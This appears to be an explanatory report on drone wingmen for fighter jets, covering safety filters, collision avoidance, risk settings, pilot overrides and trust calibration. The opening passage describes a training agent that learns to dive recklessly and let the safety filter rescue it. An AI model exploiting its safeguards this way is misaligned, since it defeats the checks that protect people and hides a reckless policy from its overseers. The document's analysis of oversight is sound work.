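An agent could learn to rely on a safety filter during training. If a perfect filter is active in every simulated flight, the agent never crashes, so it can't learn from the penalty for crashing. It could learn to dive toward the minimum altitude and let the filter pull it out. Developers could discourage this by penalizing the agent each time the filter intervenes, or by training it without the filter and adding the filter later. They would also need to count interventions in tests, because the filter could keep even an agent with a reckless policy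 above the minimum altitude.

### Keeping drones and crewed fighters apart

Engineers can map the ground in advance because it doesn't move, but a crewed teammate can turn without warning, and flying near it is part of a CCA's job. According to Military Times' *US Marine Corps advances plans for drone wingman* (2026), the US Marine Corps wants its drones to use electronic warfare to protect the crewed aircraft they escort. That may require the drones to stay fairly close.

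In spring 2025, Colonel Derek Brannon, who then led the Marine Corps' aviation planning group, said the Marines had a lot to learn about flying a drone beside an F-35 "and not hitting each other", according to TWZ's *Making Sure Wingman Drones Don’t Hit Their Crewed Companions Still A Challenge*.

By April 2026 Marine officials sounded more confident. Colonel Dan Weber, who heads the service's branch for uncrewed aircraft, said the programme was on track to meet its testing goals, according to TWZ's *F-35s Quarterbacking Drones Seen As Gateway To USMC’s 6th Gen Fighter* (2026). The officials quoted in the article did not mention separation, perhaps because the Marines had made progress on it or because nobody brought it up.

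*FQ-42 Vengeance CCA Flies Alongside F-35 Lightning II and F-15E Strike Eagle* (D'Urso, 2026) reports one of the Air Force's formation flights with crewed fighters. These flights are useful evidence, but holding formation on a planned flight is much easier than keeping clear of a fighter that suddenly has to defend itself.

By November 2026, several CCAs had used Shield AI's software to fly in formation with each other for the first time, and had also practised air combat beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). The number of possible collisions grows faster than the number of aircraft. One fighter with three drones has six pairs of aircraft to keep apart, and one with eight drones has 36.

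Control barrier functions can in principle handle this. Molnar and colleagues designed a filter that keeps an aircraft away from both other aircraft and geofences, and tested it in simulation. For the training rule of 500 feet, a simple safety function would be:

h = distance between the aircraft − 500 feet

With α at 0.1 per second, two aircraft may close at up to 250 feet per second when they are 3,000 feet apart, and at up to 50 feet per second when they are 1,000 feet apart. These are reasonable speeds for joining a formation.

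If the two aircraft were flying towards each other and closing at 1,600 feet per second, the same filter would step in when they were 16,500 feet (about three miles) apart, which would make many ordinary manoeuvres impossible. Raising α to 1 would delay the filter until they were 2,100 feet apart. But it would then have to cut the closing speed at about 50 g, which no fighter can do, compared with 5 g at the more cautious setting.

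Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematical guarantee does not cover limits on how hard an aircraft can turn or accelerate. They instead tuned the filter to keep its commands reasonable in the simulations. A usable version would have to account for those limits, as Guardrails does with its backup manoeuvre.

The filter also needs the other aircraft's current position. At a closing speed of 1,600 feet per second, a position that is one second old can be wrong by more than three times the required separation. The X-62A received its opponent's position as data, but a CCA that loses its data link has to rely on its own sensors or keep a greater distance. TWZ noted in 2025 that most existing systems for detecting and avoiding traffic are for controlled airspace, where aircraft move far more predictably than in combat.

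Even with perfect data, the designers must decide which of the pilot's possible next moves the drone should leave room for. If it leaves room only for straight flight, a sudden turn by the fighter could cause a collision. If it always leaves room for the hardest possible turn towards it, it will stay so far away that it may be little help. The two aircraft also need a rule about which one gives way, since their automatic systems could otherwise steer them into each other. The simplest rule is that the drone always gives way, so that a pilot who urgently needs to turn does not also have to think about the drone.

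Sometimes no manoeuvre can satisfy every limit. If an F-35 is descending towards a drone that is flying just above its altitude floor, the drone may have to either drop below the floor or come too close to the fighter. The smallest h shows which limit is closest to being broken, but not which matters most, so engineers have to decide the priorities in advance. If the other aircraft is crewed, the drone should drop below the floor, even if it might then hit the ground, provided that nobody is below.

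### Why a filter cannot decide when to enter enemy fire

A safety filter can keep an aircraft from hitting the ground because engineers know where the ground is and have a manoeuvre that reliably avoids it. It is harder to build a filter for enemy fire because the drone may not know where a missile launcher is, the launcher's crew will respond to what the drone does, and turning round may not end the danger.

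Even with better information, a collision filter could not determine whether a risk is worth taking, because its calculation does not include the value of the mission. In the introduction's example, a drone could stay well back from an unknown aircraft or accept more danger for a better chance of identifying it. Both options could keep the drone above the altitude floor, inside the geofence and well clear of the F-22, so the filter would allow either.

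A commander could put a geofence around a known threat, and the filter would keep the drone out. This may be sensible on a routine patrol, but the drone could not enter even for a large gain, and a crewed fighter might have to do the job instead. The geofence also doesn't protect against threats that nobody has found yet.

Fixed limits can increase the danger from an enemy. A filter that pulls a drone up to avoid a hillside can expose it to enemy fire, because its calculations don't include enemy weapons. F-16 pilots can switch Auto GCAS off when they judge that it would do more harm than good. Designers of a CCA must decide which limits a human may relax in flight and which must always apply. A human could reasonably be allowed to relax a minimum altitude that protects only the drone, but the minimum distance from a crewed teammate should be much harder to change.

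## How a pilot or commander sets the level of risk

Within its fixed limits, a drone can fly boldly or cautiously, and somebody has to tell it which the mission calls for. For crewed aircraft, the American armed forces call this instruction the "acceptable level of risk". *Simplifying the Risk Equation* (Smith, 2021) defines it as the most risk to the force that a senior commander will accept during an operation. Risk to the force means losing people and equipment, while risk to the mission means failing to achieve the objective. Smith, an Air Force major who wrote the paper as a student at the Naval War College, points out that reducing one often increases the other.

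### What the grades permit

The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 1-1, Mission Command* (2023) tells commanders to make their risk tolerance clear to subordinates, who may not accept more risk than their superior allows. The best public sources for what the grades look like are Smith's paper and *Operational Risk Management in Integrated Air Defense Systems and Operational Cyber*, a course text from the US Air Force Academy's electrical and computer engineering department (USAFA ECE). Smith's table is for a group of four warships, but he adapted it from an Air Force manual.

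| Grade | Academy course: aircraft on the way in | Smith: four warships |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No losses acceptable | Normal peacetime losses |
| Medium or moderate | Up to a 10% chance of loss | One ship out of action every 30 days |
| Significant | (not used) | One ship every 48 hours |
| High | Up to a 50% chance of loss | One ship every 12 hours |
| Extreme | (not used) | Two ships in the first exchange of fire |

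Neither column is official doctrine. The Academy's percentages are for teaching, and Smith estimated his loss rates from historical data. His rates are averages over a whole campaign, so losses in a single battle could be higher.

Under the Academy's low and medium grades, the crew must also not continue if an unexpected threat appears, but the high grade has no such rule. Each grade is a maximum, and Smith recommends staying below it when the forces and tactics allow.

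In the earlier worked example, a drone had a 10 percent chance of being lost if it flew cautiously and a 30 percent chance if it flew boldly. If all of that danger came on the way in, the medium grade would permit only the cautious option, while the high grade would permit both.

A commander can also set different risk levels for different kinds of equipment. In Smith's example, an aircraft carrier operates at moderate risk and its escorts at significant risk, because the commander will need the carrier later. A commander could likewise set a high risk level for the drones and a low one for the F-22 they fly with, which is a plain-language way of giving the two kinds of aircraft separate weights.

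### What a trained crew adds to the instruction

Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Admiral Chester Nimitz told two of his admirals to follow "the principle of calculated risk". They were not to expose their ships to a superior force without a good prospect of doing greater damage to the enemy. Smith objects that the instruction did not tell them what losses to accept, but they had the experience to work that out.

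Some orders are even vaguer. On 11 September 2001, Lieutenant Colonel Marshall Webb was on the American east coast with seven Air Force helicopters. For the next week, his crews flew rescue and medical missions on a spoken order to "go help Americans". They often flew through dust that kept police and civilian helicopters on the ground. The US Air Force presents this as a model of good command, although nobody gave Webb a risk level. His crews knew why the missions mattered and could judge how much danger the missions justified.

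An agent needs the instruction as a number, a mode or a boundary, and even a simple grade like "no losses acceptable" is hard to convert. An engineer has to choose a limit on the chance of loss, such as one in 1,000 or one in 10,000, which the commander never stated. The limit can't be zero, because every flight carries some chance of loss and the agent would never take off.

A limit of 10 percent is also ambiguous because it could apply to each aircraft or to the whole group. If four drones each have an independent 3 percent chance of being lost, each one is well within the limit, but the chance of losing at least one is about 11 percent (1 − 0.97⁴). A crew can ask the commander which meaning was intended, but an engineer has to settle the question for the drones before the flight.

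The agent needs a self-preservation weight as well as a maximum risk, because a maximum doesn't set how much benefit must justify a given risk. Under the Academy's high grade, an agent that only tries to succeed within the limit would raise the drone's chance of loss from 30 to 50 percent for one more point of success. Air Force doctrine warns against this kind of trade, because even a small risk may not be justified when the benefit is doubtful.

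People can also object to an instruction. In Smith's scheme, a commander who can't do the job within the permitted level of risk can ask for more forces. The superior may then send them, raise the level or accept a greater risk to the mission. A drone can object in this way only if its designers gave it a way to report that no permitted option will work.

### Four ways to give the instruction to a drone

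The table compares four methods. Its division of authority is one reasonable design and does not describe a particular CCA.

| Method | Who can change it | When | If the radio link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a mode | The pilot, within a range set by the commander | At any time | The last mode stays in force unless it expires |
| Ranking priorities | The commander ranks the losses, and the pilot ranks the tasks | Before flight for losses, in flight for tasks | The ranking still applies, but the tasks may be out of date |
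| Fixing limits | The commander, though the pilot may relax some | Mostly before flight | Area and fuel limits still work, but keeping clear of the fighter depends on the drone's sensors |
| Self-adjustment | Engineers write the rule | The software adjusts continuously | The drone keeps adapting, but only to what it can sense |

A **mode** is the quickest option for a busy pilot because one command can change many settings at once. For the same reason, its effects are easy to misunderstand. A pilot who selects "high risk" to send a drone towards a threat probably doesn't want it to also fly closer to the F-22. The pilot may also forget to change the mode back after an important task, so that the drone takes too much risk on the next routine patrol.

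The commander may want to limit which risk modes some pilots can choose. The Department of the Air Force's *Risk Management* (2026), an instruction that is not specific to combat, requires approval from someone with more authority for a greater risk. On that principle, a pilot might be free to choose low or medium risk but need permission for high. Requesting permission in flight takes time and a working radio, so the commander could grant it before take-off for named tasks.

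**Priorities** are easy to state but can produce absurd choices if the agent follows them strictly. If completing the task ranks above saving the drone, the agent will accept any amount of danger for the smallest gain in the chance of success. If saving the drone ranks first, its best choice is to stay at the base. Strict priorities work better where one loss is always far worse than another, as with the pilot's life and the drone. Even then, the drone might abandon an important task to slightly reduce the chance of a collision.

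A pilot can set a drone's risk without thinking about probabilities by ranking tasks instead of losses. Sending the drone to do the dangerous job first, for example, sets its risk indirectly.

**Limits** are the easiest of the four to check, because anyone can see from a recording whether the drone obeyed them. If a drone burns 10 kilograms of fuel a minute and is 40 minutes from base, it needs 400 kilograms to get home. With a reserve of 100 kilograms, it must turn back when it has 500 left. Doubling the reserve protects it better against headwinds or a detour, but leaves ten fewer minutes for the task.

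The weakness of limits is that somebody sets them before knowing what will happen. Air Force doctrine says that a "red line" on the risk a trusted subordinate may take can make it harder to react to changing circumstances. It gives the example of Linebacker II, the bombing of North Vietnam in December 1972. Staff at a headquarters in Nebraska planned most of the B-52 missions, specified details as small as the bank angle in some turns, and would not listen to returning crews. The North Vietnamese shot down or damaged 24 of the bombers, and the doctrine suggests that giving crews more freedom might have saved aircraft and lives.

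That argument depends on the subordinate having good judgement. The same doctrine accepts that commanders should make decisions themselves when subordinates lack the ability, knowledge or awareness to do so. The doctrine is about people, but an air force that applied it to agents would start with narrow limits and widen them as an agent proved itself.

**Self-adjustment** lets the agent change its own risk level faster than a pilot could change a setting. But the same order can then produce bold flying at one moment and cautious flying a minute later, for reasons the pilot can't see. A bad threat estimate also does more harm, because an agent that overestimates the threat will both misjudge its options and choose among them more cautiously.

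A commander can combine the methods. For example, a limit could cap the chance of losing the drone, and the pilot could choose a mode below that cap. The agent would then adjust itself only within the chosen mode.

### When the radio link fails

Under Air Force doctrine, people who lose contact with headquarters should keep making decisions that fit the commander's intent. A drone that loses contact has only the instructions already on board and whatever it can sense, and those instructions become less reliable over time.

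In the earlier example, success was worth 20 units and the drone 10, so flying boldly was the better choice, with a gain of 3.0 against a loss of 2.0. Suppose that in each minute without contact there is a 5 percent chance that the task stops mattering, perhaps because the fighter has left. After eight minutes, the expected value of success is about 13.3 (20 × 0.95⁸). The gain from flying boldly is now slightly below the loss of 2.0, so the drone should switch to flying cautiously.

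Designers could make a bold setting expire after a fixed time. But an enemy may jam the radio just when the pilot most needs help, and if the limit is short, the drone would then become cautious and leave the crewed fighter to face the threat alone. The right time limit therefore depends on the task. The commander could tell a drone on a routine patrol to go home as soon as it loses contact, and one that is protecting a fighter to carry on for several minutes.

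The pilot also has to know the rule, because a drone without a link can't transmit its next action. A simple rule that the pilot remembers may be safer than a more complex one that leads to behavior the pilot can't predict.

### An experiment with three levels of control

Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, tested how people use several of these methods. They recruited 60 people at a university to fly a simulated aircraft alongside one flown by a rule-based agent. All the participants had experience with video games, but they were not chosen for flying experience.

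In each four-minute round, the team had to identify targets on a map and then the weapons of the hostile ones. Identifying a target was safe, but identifying a weapon meant flying within its range, which could damage the aircraft. The agent's aircraft resisted damage better than the human's.

Participants could control the agent in three ways:

- In automatic mode, the agent chose where to search and whether to look for weapons as well as targets. The second choice depended on a "risk level", which the software calculated from the agent's remaining health and the number of hostile targets nearby.
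- In priorities mode, the participant made those two choices and the agent planned its own path.
- In override mode, the participant sent the agent to a particular point or told it to hold its position.

The scoring made the human's aircraft worth up to 3.7 times as much as the agent's. The penalty was 300 points for losing the agent's aircraft and 400 for losing the human's. Losing the human's aircraft also forfeited a bonus of up to 700 points for finishing with full health.

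Before the four scored rounds, 20 participants read a six-page "model card" that described how the agent made decisions and what it did well or badly. Another 20 flew a practice round with the agent. The last 20 learned only how to command it and practised without it.

All three groups used priorities mode more than 70 percent of the time. The group that had read the document used override more, and automatic mode less, than the other groups. The group that had practised with the agent used automatic mode the most, especially in the first two rounds. Six people who had not practised with the agent said they avoided automatic mode because they didn't understand it and wouldn't risk trying it in a scored round.

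The document explained the formula behind the risk level, but most participants found the agent's formulas too complicated to use during the game. They found it more useful to know how the agent planned its path and chose targets, and that its aircraft was harder to damage. Publishing the formula for a self-adjusting agent may therefore not help a pilot predict what the agent will do.

Both kinds of preparation made participants more willing to send the agent after weapons. The group with no preparation moved towards the same strategy in later rounds, so preparation mainly helped people find it sooner.

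| Preparation | Average score | Standard deviation | Quiz on the agent (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,275 | 236 | 1.50 |
| Document | 1,287 | 140 | 1.85 |
| Practice round | 1,295 | 253 | 1.84 |

The groups' average scores barely differed, and the differences in score spread and quiz results were not statistically significant. The practice group reported more effort and frustration than the others. Bowers and colleagues also asked about trust after the last round but don't report the answers, so we can't tell from the experiment whether either kind of preparation made people trust the agent more.

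Bowers and colleagues conclude that the document made people too conservative. Many who read it gave all the dangerous work to the agent and typically scored about 1,300. To score much higher, participants had to finish early, and they had to identify some weapons themselves because the agent could not reach them all in time. Many who tried this lost more points through damage than they gained.

The "conservative" participants took few risks themselves but were bold with the agent, which is how air forces hope pilots will use CCAs. Their average score was no worse than the others', and they had the highest scores in the final round. Real pilots might reasonably prefer this strategy even if it ruled out the best results, because they would be risking their lives instead of points.

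The experiment also did not compare automatic mode with a fixed risk setting under otherwise equal conditions, so it can't show which works better. Participants chose their own modes. Some never sent the agent a command, and seven steered it from point to point, often neglecting their own aircraft until it took heavy damage.

### Adapting to the pilot

Because people differed so much, Bowers and colleagues advise designers to allow for each user's risk tolerance and preferred level of control. Collins Aerospace's Sidekick, the software that flew the General Atomics prototype in February 2026, may do something similar. Airforce Technology reports that Collins designed it to adjust to "pilot preferences and specific mission requirements", but the article gives no source or test result, so this is best treated as the maker's claim.

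The claim could mean that a pilot chooses options before take-off or that the software learns from the pilot's behaviour. Learning would be riskier, because if a pilot kept calling a drone back when its flying was merely unfamiliar, the software might become permanently more cautious. It could also learn to take more risk than the commander allows, so any adaptation would need to stay within the commander's limits.

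The accounts by Airforce Technology and Stassis do not show whether American CCAs, which are not yet in service, have a risk setting that a pilot can change. Airforce Technology does not mention one, and Stassis does not list the orders that the F-22 pilot could send to the YFQ-44A. An air force might keep such a setting secret, because knowing it would help an enemy predict what the drone would do.

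### Measuring whether a wingman moves as expected

After choosing a setting, the pilot still has to see from the drone's flying that the setting has taken effect. *Loyal Wingman Assessment* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2024) proposes five measures of whether a drone moves in a way a human pilot would find natural and comfortable.

Three of the measures assess naturalness, using the drone's velocity, acceleration and jerk, which is how quickly the acceleration changes. A computer squares each value at every moment of the flight and averages the squares. Engineers then compare each average with a threshold based on human pilots in that type of aircraft.

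Squaring makes sudden movements count for more. Suppose one drone has a jerk of 1 metre per second cubed in each of ten seconds, and another has a jerk of 10 in one second and none in the other nine. The plain average is 1 for both, but the average of the squares is 1 for the first drone and 10 for the second.

The other two measures cover comfort. One is the shortest distance between the drone and the pilot's aircraft. The other counts the moments when the two are dangerously close, or closing so fast that they could soon collide. For first trials, Dantas and colleagues suggest treating anything under half a nautical mile (about 3,000 feet) as dangerously close. That is six times the 500-foot training minimum, so the measure would count a drone in ordinary close formation as a constant collision risk.

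Dantas and colleagues planned to test the measures by having military pilots fly simulated patrols with a drone and then rate its behaviour. Until pilots' ratings confirm them, the measures are only a reasonable guess about what pilots notice. They cover only how the drone moves and how close it comes to the pilot. A drone that flew smoothly and kept a comfortable distance would score well on all five measures, even if it turned back from every threat.

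## Supervising autonomous wingmen and deciding when to override them

Even a drone with the right risk setting will sometimes do something its pilot did not expect, and the pilot may have only seconds to decide whether to let it continue. Major Greg Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate a CCA, met this problem while testing the YFQ-42A. In *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026), he writes that his greatest challenge was the moment when one keystroke changed his job from pilot to supervisor, not the need to fix errors at high speed. He compares the supervisor's job to handling a dog.

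### An inappropriate turn

All the American CCA designs share what Search calls an autonomy core. On its first live flight in one of these aircraft, the agent had to hold an altitude and an airspeed while staying inside a defined area of the map, which meant working out which way to turn. Search thinks a human or an ordinary autopilot would find this easy. The aircraft made an inappropriate turn, and he commanded a heading that the team had planned in advance, to reduce the chance that the jet would turn in a direction nobody expected and hit another aircraft.

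Intervening was easy and carried little risk on that flight, because the team had a heading ready, an expert was on call and nobody's safety depended on finishing the task. Search points out that conditions in combat will not be so controlled.

Aircrews have traditionally treated unexpected behaviour as a malfunction, which is sensible for software that follows written rules. But engineers build agents to find solutions that the operator may not think of, so an agent's unexpected behaviour can be correct. Search wants operators to expect surprises and judge them on their merits. Otherwise, he argues, they will fall back on intuition under stress and reject anything they don't understand.

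Search gives the example of a routine patrol in which one corner of the area becomes unavailable. A human would barely change the route, but an agent might cut the corner to cover more ground, and an operator could easily mistake this for a fault. The example is hypothetical, and Search judged the one surprise he describes from a real flight to be wrong. His article is better evidence that agents surprise their operators than that the surprises are often good. Falco's head-on attacks in the AlphaDogfight Trials are a stronger example, because pilots found them strange but they worked, at least in simulation.

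### A manual for supervising agents

Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of CCA flying manuals. Search, who has reviewed them, says operators still have no guidance on how to tell a clever agent from a broken one. He proposes a single manual for supervising agents on any aircraft, with a different way of judging risk from the one in existing manuals.

The manual would grade each task by how hard it is for the agent, not for a person. A pilot with 20 years of close air support in the F-16 might struggle to switch to the B-2 bomber's mission. An agent only turns inputs into outputs, so if it learned close air support in a rectangular area, it may adapt more easily to a strike mission than to close air support in an area of another shape. Search would therefore classify small tasks, such as staying inside a boundary, and have operators compare the day's conditions with the agent's training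 conditions.

He would also replace intuition with measured probabilities. Simulators could produce a heat map of how reliable the agent is at different tasks. Operators would still have to judge how well the map applies to a live mission, where sensor data may be worse than in training. Even an agent with ten thousand years of perfect training data would make mistakes if its latest software update had a bug.

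Finally, the manual would count the operator's attention as one of the agent's inputs. A fighter pilot flying at maximum speed to intercept an enemy may be able to send a command only once every five minutes. A task that needs frequent commands should therefore get a higher difficulty grade when that pilot supervises it than when an operator on the ground with nothing else to do supervises it.

Search admits that turning all this into probabilities won't be easy, and he doesn't offer a formula. A small calculation shows how an operator could use them.

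### Whether to override a surprise

In an invented example, an agent makes 1,000 decisions that its pilot can see. Ten are faulty, and nine of those look surprising. Fifty of the sound decisions look surprising too. The pilot therefore sees 59 surprising decisions, and the chance that any one of them is faulty is 9 ÷ 59, or about 15 percent.

Although most surprises are sound, it can still be right to override them. Suppose a needless override costs 1 unit, an unchecked fault costs 20, and an override always prevents the fault. The expected costs are:

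letting the drone continue = 0.153 × 20 = 3.05

overriding it = 0.847 × 1 = 0.85

The pilot should override. If the loss from an unchecked fault is only 3, letting the drone continue has an expected loss of 0.46, and the pilot should leave it alone. The choice changes when the loss from a fault is about 5.6 times the loss from a needless override (50 ÷ 9).

The harm from a fault might be 20 when the drone is close to a crewed fighter and 3 when it is searching an empty area, so an odd turn can justify an override near the fighter but not over the empty area. On the YFQ-42A's test flight, a collision would have been far worse than an interrupted test, so Search would have been right to intervene even if the turn had later proved sound.

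The break-even point moves as the pilot learns or the agent improves:

| Situation | Surprises per 1,000 decisions | Chance that a surprise is a fault | Override if a fault costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 59 | 15% | 5.6 |
| Pilot learns the agent's habits, and only 10 sound decisions look surprising | 19 | 47% | 1.1 |
| Agent improves and makes only 2 faulty decisions | 52 | 3.5% | 28 |

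A pilot who knows the agent well sees fewer surprises but should take each one more seriously. With a more reliable agent, the pilot should let a surprise continue even when a fault would cause a loss of 20. Software updates are therefore awkward for operators, because an override rule that suited the old version may produce too many overrides of the new one, or too few if the update made the agent less reliable.

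In practice, an override can come too late or send the drone somewhere just as bad. If the harm from a fault is set at 20, overriding is still worthwhile in the original example when it prevents that harm at least 28 percent of the time (50 ÷ 180). Some faults leave no time to override, so fixed limits in software have to handle them. Peter Hancock, a psychologist who studies trust in technology, compares fast automation to an air bag, which would be useless if it waited for a person's approval (quoted in Sue Halpern's New Yorker article, reposted by Low (2022) in *Air Force AI Fighter Pilots Are Strapped In*).

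When there is time, the pilot may be able to check what the drone has seen before deciding. If a check carries a loss of 0.3 units and always gives the right answer, it is better than the best choice in either case above, where the expected losses are 0.85 and 0.46.

The calculation also leaves one faulty decision that doesn't look surprising, which a pilot who reacts only to surprises will miss. Excess caution, which is hard to notice, could easily be such a fault.

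### Trust that matches reliability

*Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) gives an exact test of whether a pilot's trust is calibrated, meaning matched to the agent's reliability. The test, which Taylor takes from Okamura and Yamada, compares three probabilities: the agent's real chance of success, the pilot's estimate of that chance, and the pilot's chance of success doing the task manually.

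Suppose a pilot would succeed at a task 80 percent of the time. If the agent's true success rate is 70 percent but the pilot thinks it is 90 percent, the pilot over-trusts the agent and hands over a task that a human would do better. If the true rate is 95 percent but the pilot thinks it is 60 percent, the pilot under-trusts the agent and keeps a task that the agent would do better. If the true rate is 95 percent and the pilot thinks it is 85 percent, the estimate is wrong but the agent still gets the task, so this test counts it as neither over-trust nor under-trust.

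The decision to override an agent should depend on the pilot's actual chance of success in the cockpit at that moment. A pilot who could direct a drone successfully 80 percent of the time from a quiet console might manage only 50 percent while also flying a fighter and avoiding a threat. An agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time should then keep the task, even though relying on it would be excessive at the console.

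### Measuring trust in flight

The X-62A's dogfights were part of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which, according to DARPA's *ACE*, also aimed to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" trust in combat autonomy. Increasing trust can conflict with calibrating it. Taylor, whose company SoarTech built the programme's model of trust, notes that a display must sometimes prompt the user to trust the system less.

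The programme's test flights with L-29 jet trainers took place in March 2021, according to Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat*. *Automating Flight Control* explains that the agent generated commands and a safety pilot carried them out, while cockpit sensors recorded the pilot's physiological responses. DARPA planned to track where pilots pointed their heads and eyes, on the theory that a pilot who keeps looking outside instead of working on the battle-management task doesn't trust the agent. It also considered a measure used for self-driving cars, the distance travelled between disengagements.

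Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, report a live-flight experiment with nine evaluation pilots and nine combat scenarios. An agent controlled the pilot's own aircraft in a dogfight while the pilot did a separate mission-management task. The researchers recorded how often pilots disengaged the agent, what share of their attention they spent checking on it and how hard they were working. They validated these measures against conventional trust questionnaires and concluded that they could track indicators of trust in real time.

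The experiment measured how much each pilot relied on an agent, but left for later work whether that trust was too high, too low or appropriate. Kohler's report that the safety switch went unused in the X-62A dogfights likewise doesn't show whether the pilots' reliance was warranted.

Halpern watched a simulator test that shows how easily observers can misread an override. An agent flew an Air National Guard pilot's jet while he played a simple game in which his eight aircraft had to shoot down eight others. The researchers had arranged some fights for him to win and others to put him in danger. He could end a fight at any time by "paddling off", which they treated as a sign of distrust.

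He stopped one fight when he was not in imminent danger, and also disengaged the agent when it could have reached a good attacking position. He told a researcher that he wanted to learn "what is too conservative, and what is going to get me killed". A graduate student who had helped design the experiment told him that he had violated its construct by overriding an agent that was performing well. But needless overrides do almost no harm in a simulator, and he was using them to learn the agent's limits, which could be a reasonable way to calibrate trust. The researcher said that most of the other pilots trusted the agent when it behaved appropriately and took over when it didn't. One exception was a pilot who had recently ejected from an aircraft and was deeply suspicious of the technology.

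In a later experiment partly funded by DARPA, Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system designed to improve how pilots divide their attention. Participants did non-flying tasks during live combat manoeuvres while a simulated agent appeared to control the aircraft. Smith and Schnell measured eye gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust with and without the system. With it on, performance and trust rose and workload fell.

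This result is encouraging because the pilots did better without having to work harder. It is more convincing on attention than on trust, because more trust is an improvement only if the agent is trustworthy, and these agents' control was only simulated.

Pilots may also be better able to judge how much to trust an agent if they can see what it is about to do. SoarTech tried three cues in a virtual-reality headset. The first showed whether the agent classed its position as offensive, neutral or defensive. Pilots found it useful, although some wanted to see it only when the agent was on the defensive. The second estimated the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. This estimate was hard to compute, and Taylor says it must be reliable to be useful. The third warned of coming manoeuvres but did not fully work during the evaluation.

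The designers also had to slow the displays down because the agents reassessed the fight several times a second, faster than a person could follow. Even an accurate display could make a sound agent look indecisive if it changed that often.

### First impressions and shared software

A pilot's trust also depends on when an agent makes its mistakes. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, had 28 people direct four simulated CCAs from a tablet in an F-16 simulator. Half were military pilots averaging about 1,600 flight hours, and the others had little or no flying experience. In each of four missions, participants used a confidence score from the drones' combined sensors to help tell real targets from decoys. They rated their trust in the system from 1 to 5 during the missions.

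Each mission had five scores to judge. In one mission all five were accurate, and in another none were. One mission began with three accurate scores and ended with two misleading ones, and the remaining mission did the reverse. (The paper's design summary lists two of the missions differently, but the results make sense only with the order given in its text.) Average trust was 3.82 in the two missions that began with accurate scores and 2.37 in the two that began with misleading ones. A change in accuracy partway through made no significant difference to trust.

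Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy anchors trust. Their data fit that explanation, but three of the five scores in every mission came from the opening, so people may have been responding to what the system did most of the time. Separating the two explanations would require a mission in which the system performs badly at first but well most of the time.

If first impressions matter this much, a pilot could keep trusting a drone that flew well early in a sortie even after jamming has made its sensors unreliable. The problem might be worse in combat than in the experiment, because participants soon learned whether each decision had been right, while a pilot may not find out until after landing, if at all. However, the study measured trust in advice about targets, and people may react differently when a drone makes an odd turn.

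PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* reports that an unreliable drone did not significantly reduce pilots' trust in the other drones. In a simulator, 13 experienced fighter pilots each watched groups of four CCAs for errors, reported unusual behaviour and chose one drone for a strike. Each pilot made 24 observations of drones, some reliable and some not.

With so few pilots, the study could have missed a modest effect. Judging each drone separately is sensible if the cause is a damaged sensor, but could be a serious mistake if the drones run the same agent. A faulty software update would affect all of them, and one drone's strange turn should then make the pilot more suspicious of the rest. Pilots need to know which kind of fault they are seeing to calibrate their trust.

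### How many drones one pilot can supervise

In December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, warned that a "massive cognitive load" was already overwhelming operators. He fears that connecting them to CCAs and every available sensor could give them more data than they can handle. Trevithick reports Cropsey's view that the system behind the display can be as complex as a mobile phone if it is as simple to use, and that the decisions left to the pilot should be largely intuitive.

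Search says people often ask him how many drones he can fly at once. The answer is one if he is landing it with a joystick, but it could be hundreds if he is managing patrols in fixed areas. The proposed ratios of three to eight drones per crewed fighter therefore mean little without a description of what the drones need from the pilot.

A rough estimate is:

number of drones = share of attention available × time between commands ÷ time per command

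Suppose each drone needs a ten-second command every two minutes, and the pilot can spend a quarter of the time giving commands. The pilot can then supervise three drones (0.25 × 120 ÷ 10). For the pilot to supervise eight, each drone would have to go five minutes and 20 seconds between commands. If a threat cuts the pilot's available time to 10 percent, the pilot can supervise only one. These numbers are optimistic, because two drones may need the pilot at the same moment.

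Surprises add to the pilot's workload. If each drone makes one visible decision a minute, the rates in the override example give about 11 surprises an hour from three drones and 28 from eight. For a pilot who knows the agent's habits, eight drones would produce about nine. In this example, familiarity with the agent prevents more surprises than cutting the fleet from eight drones to three.

Live tests have used fewer drones per crewed aircraft than proposed. The Operator Performance Laboratory (2024), a flight-test centre at the University of Iowa, describes flights with Lockheed Martin in which a battle manager aboard an L-39 jet assigned targets to two AI-controlled L-29s. A later demonstration also used one crewed aircraft and two stand-ins for CCAs (Operator Performance Laboratory, 2026). The drones launched, patrolled, engaged virtual threats and returned autonomously, while the human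 gave orders from a tablet.

Scielzo and Lin's simulator study and the one PsyPost reported both gave each person four drones. Neither tested how many drones a person can direct before performance breaks down. In some missions, Scielzo and Lin added a second task, avoiding boats that had turned hostile, but found little consistent effect on performance. They suspect the task was too easy. These experiments show that people can direct four simulated drones for a short time, which is weak support for having one person direct eight in combat.

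Giving the agent more to do can reduce overload, but it can also leave the human less ready to intervene. *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* (2024) compares two automated pilots on simulated surveillance missions. One followed waypoints and needed a human to steer it away from ships that could damage the aircraft. The other avoided the ships itself, which reduced damage and made the team's results more predictable, though missions took longer. But 44.4 percent of participants passed a question about the situation when using the more capable pilot, compared with 70.3 percent when using the simpler one.

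The capable pilot was still the safer choice in that experiment. But when it fails, a human who has lost track of events is less likely to choose the right override. Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues warn that a heavy workload may also push operators to rely on a system that hasn't proved reliable. A pilot with eight drones might stop overriding them because there is no time to check them.

### Freedom to improvise or predictable behaviour

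Search thinks the Air Force is paying for an agent's ability to improvise. He argues that if it won't let agents improvise, it should buy more remote-controlled drones or air-to-air missiles instead.

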